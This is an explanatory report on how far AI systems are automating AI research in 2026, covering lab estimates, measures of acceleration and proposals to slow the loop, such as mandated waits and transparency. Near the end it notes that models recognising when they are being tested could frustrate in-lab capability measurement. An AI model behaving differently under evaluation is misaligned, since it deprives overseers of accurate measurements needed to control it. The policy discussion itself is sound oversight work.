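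Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% at the start of spring. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if it is exactly right, research may not have sped up much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people had to do the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli's formula, which lets some tasks partly replace others, gives a limit of about 2.2 times.

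In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

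Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements could both be true if the effect was new, or if AI's help made up for ideas getting harder to find. But he was describing his own company's products, while the October report was based on measurements.

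AI progress has sped up on some public measures, though probably not because of automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The change began in 2024, when AI was still doing little research. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically.

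Outsiders cannot tell from any of these figures whether one lab has begun to pull away. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to require standardised reports, because a lab uses its newest systems internally first and could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing.

### Slowing the loop

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more direct restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Among other rules for frontier labs, he wants a law requiring them to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it regulates.

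In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum time for each trip round the loop. If every lab had to wait 90 days, a rival three months behind could never be more than one generation behind. If ability doubled with each generation, the same three-month delay would then leave the leader at most twice as capable as the rival, instead of more than 2.8 times as in the example.

The delay might shrink if labs could sell the new model during the wait, because rivals could study it and train on its answers before its owner used it for research. The rule would lose that benefit if labs also had to keep the model off the market.

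A lab could also try to avoid the rule by taking many small steps, none of which produces a "much stronger" model. Ord lists a limit on how much capability may increase each month, which would be harder to avoid this way. But someone would have to measure capability inside the lab, and models that recognise when they are being tested could make that difficult.

Kokotajlo now also argues for delay. *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, proposes that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent so that neither feels forced to race, as he explained on a Lawfare podcast. This openness would make it hard for any lab to keep to itself the ideas that a long lead depends on. The plan would let the largest training runs grow about a millionfold by 2035 while slowing the discovery of better algorithms. Forethought doubts that this combination would work, because larger training runs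 make better algorithms easier to notice.
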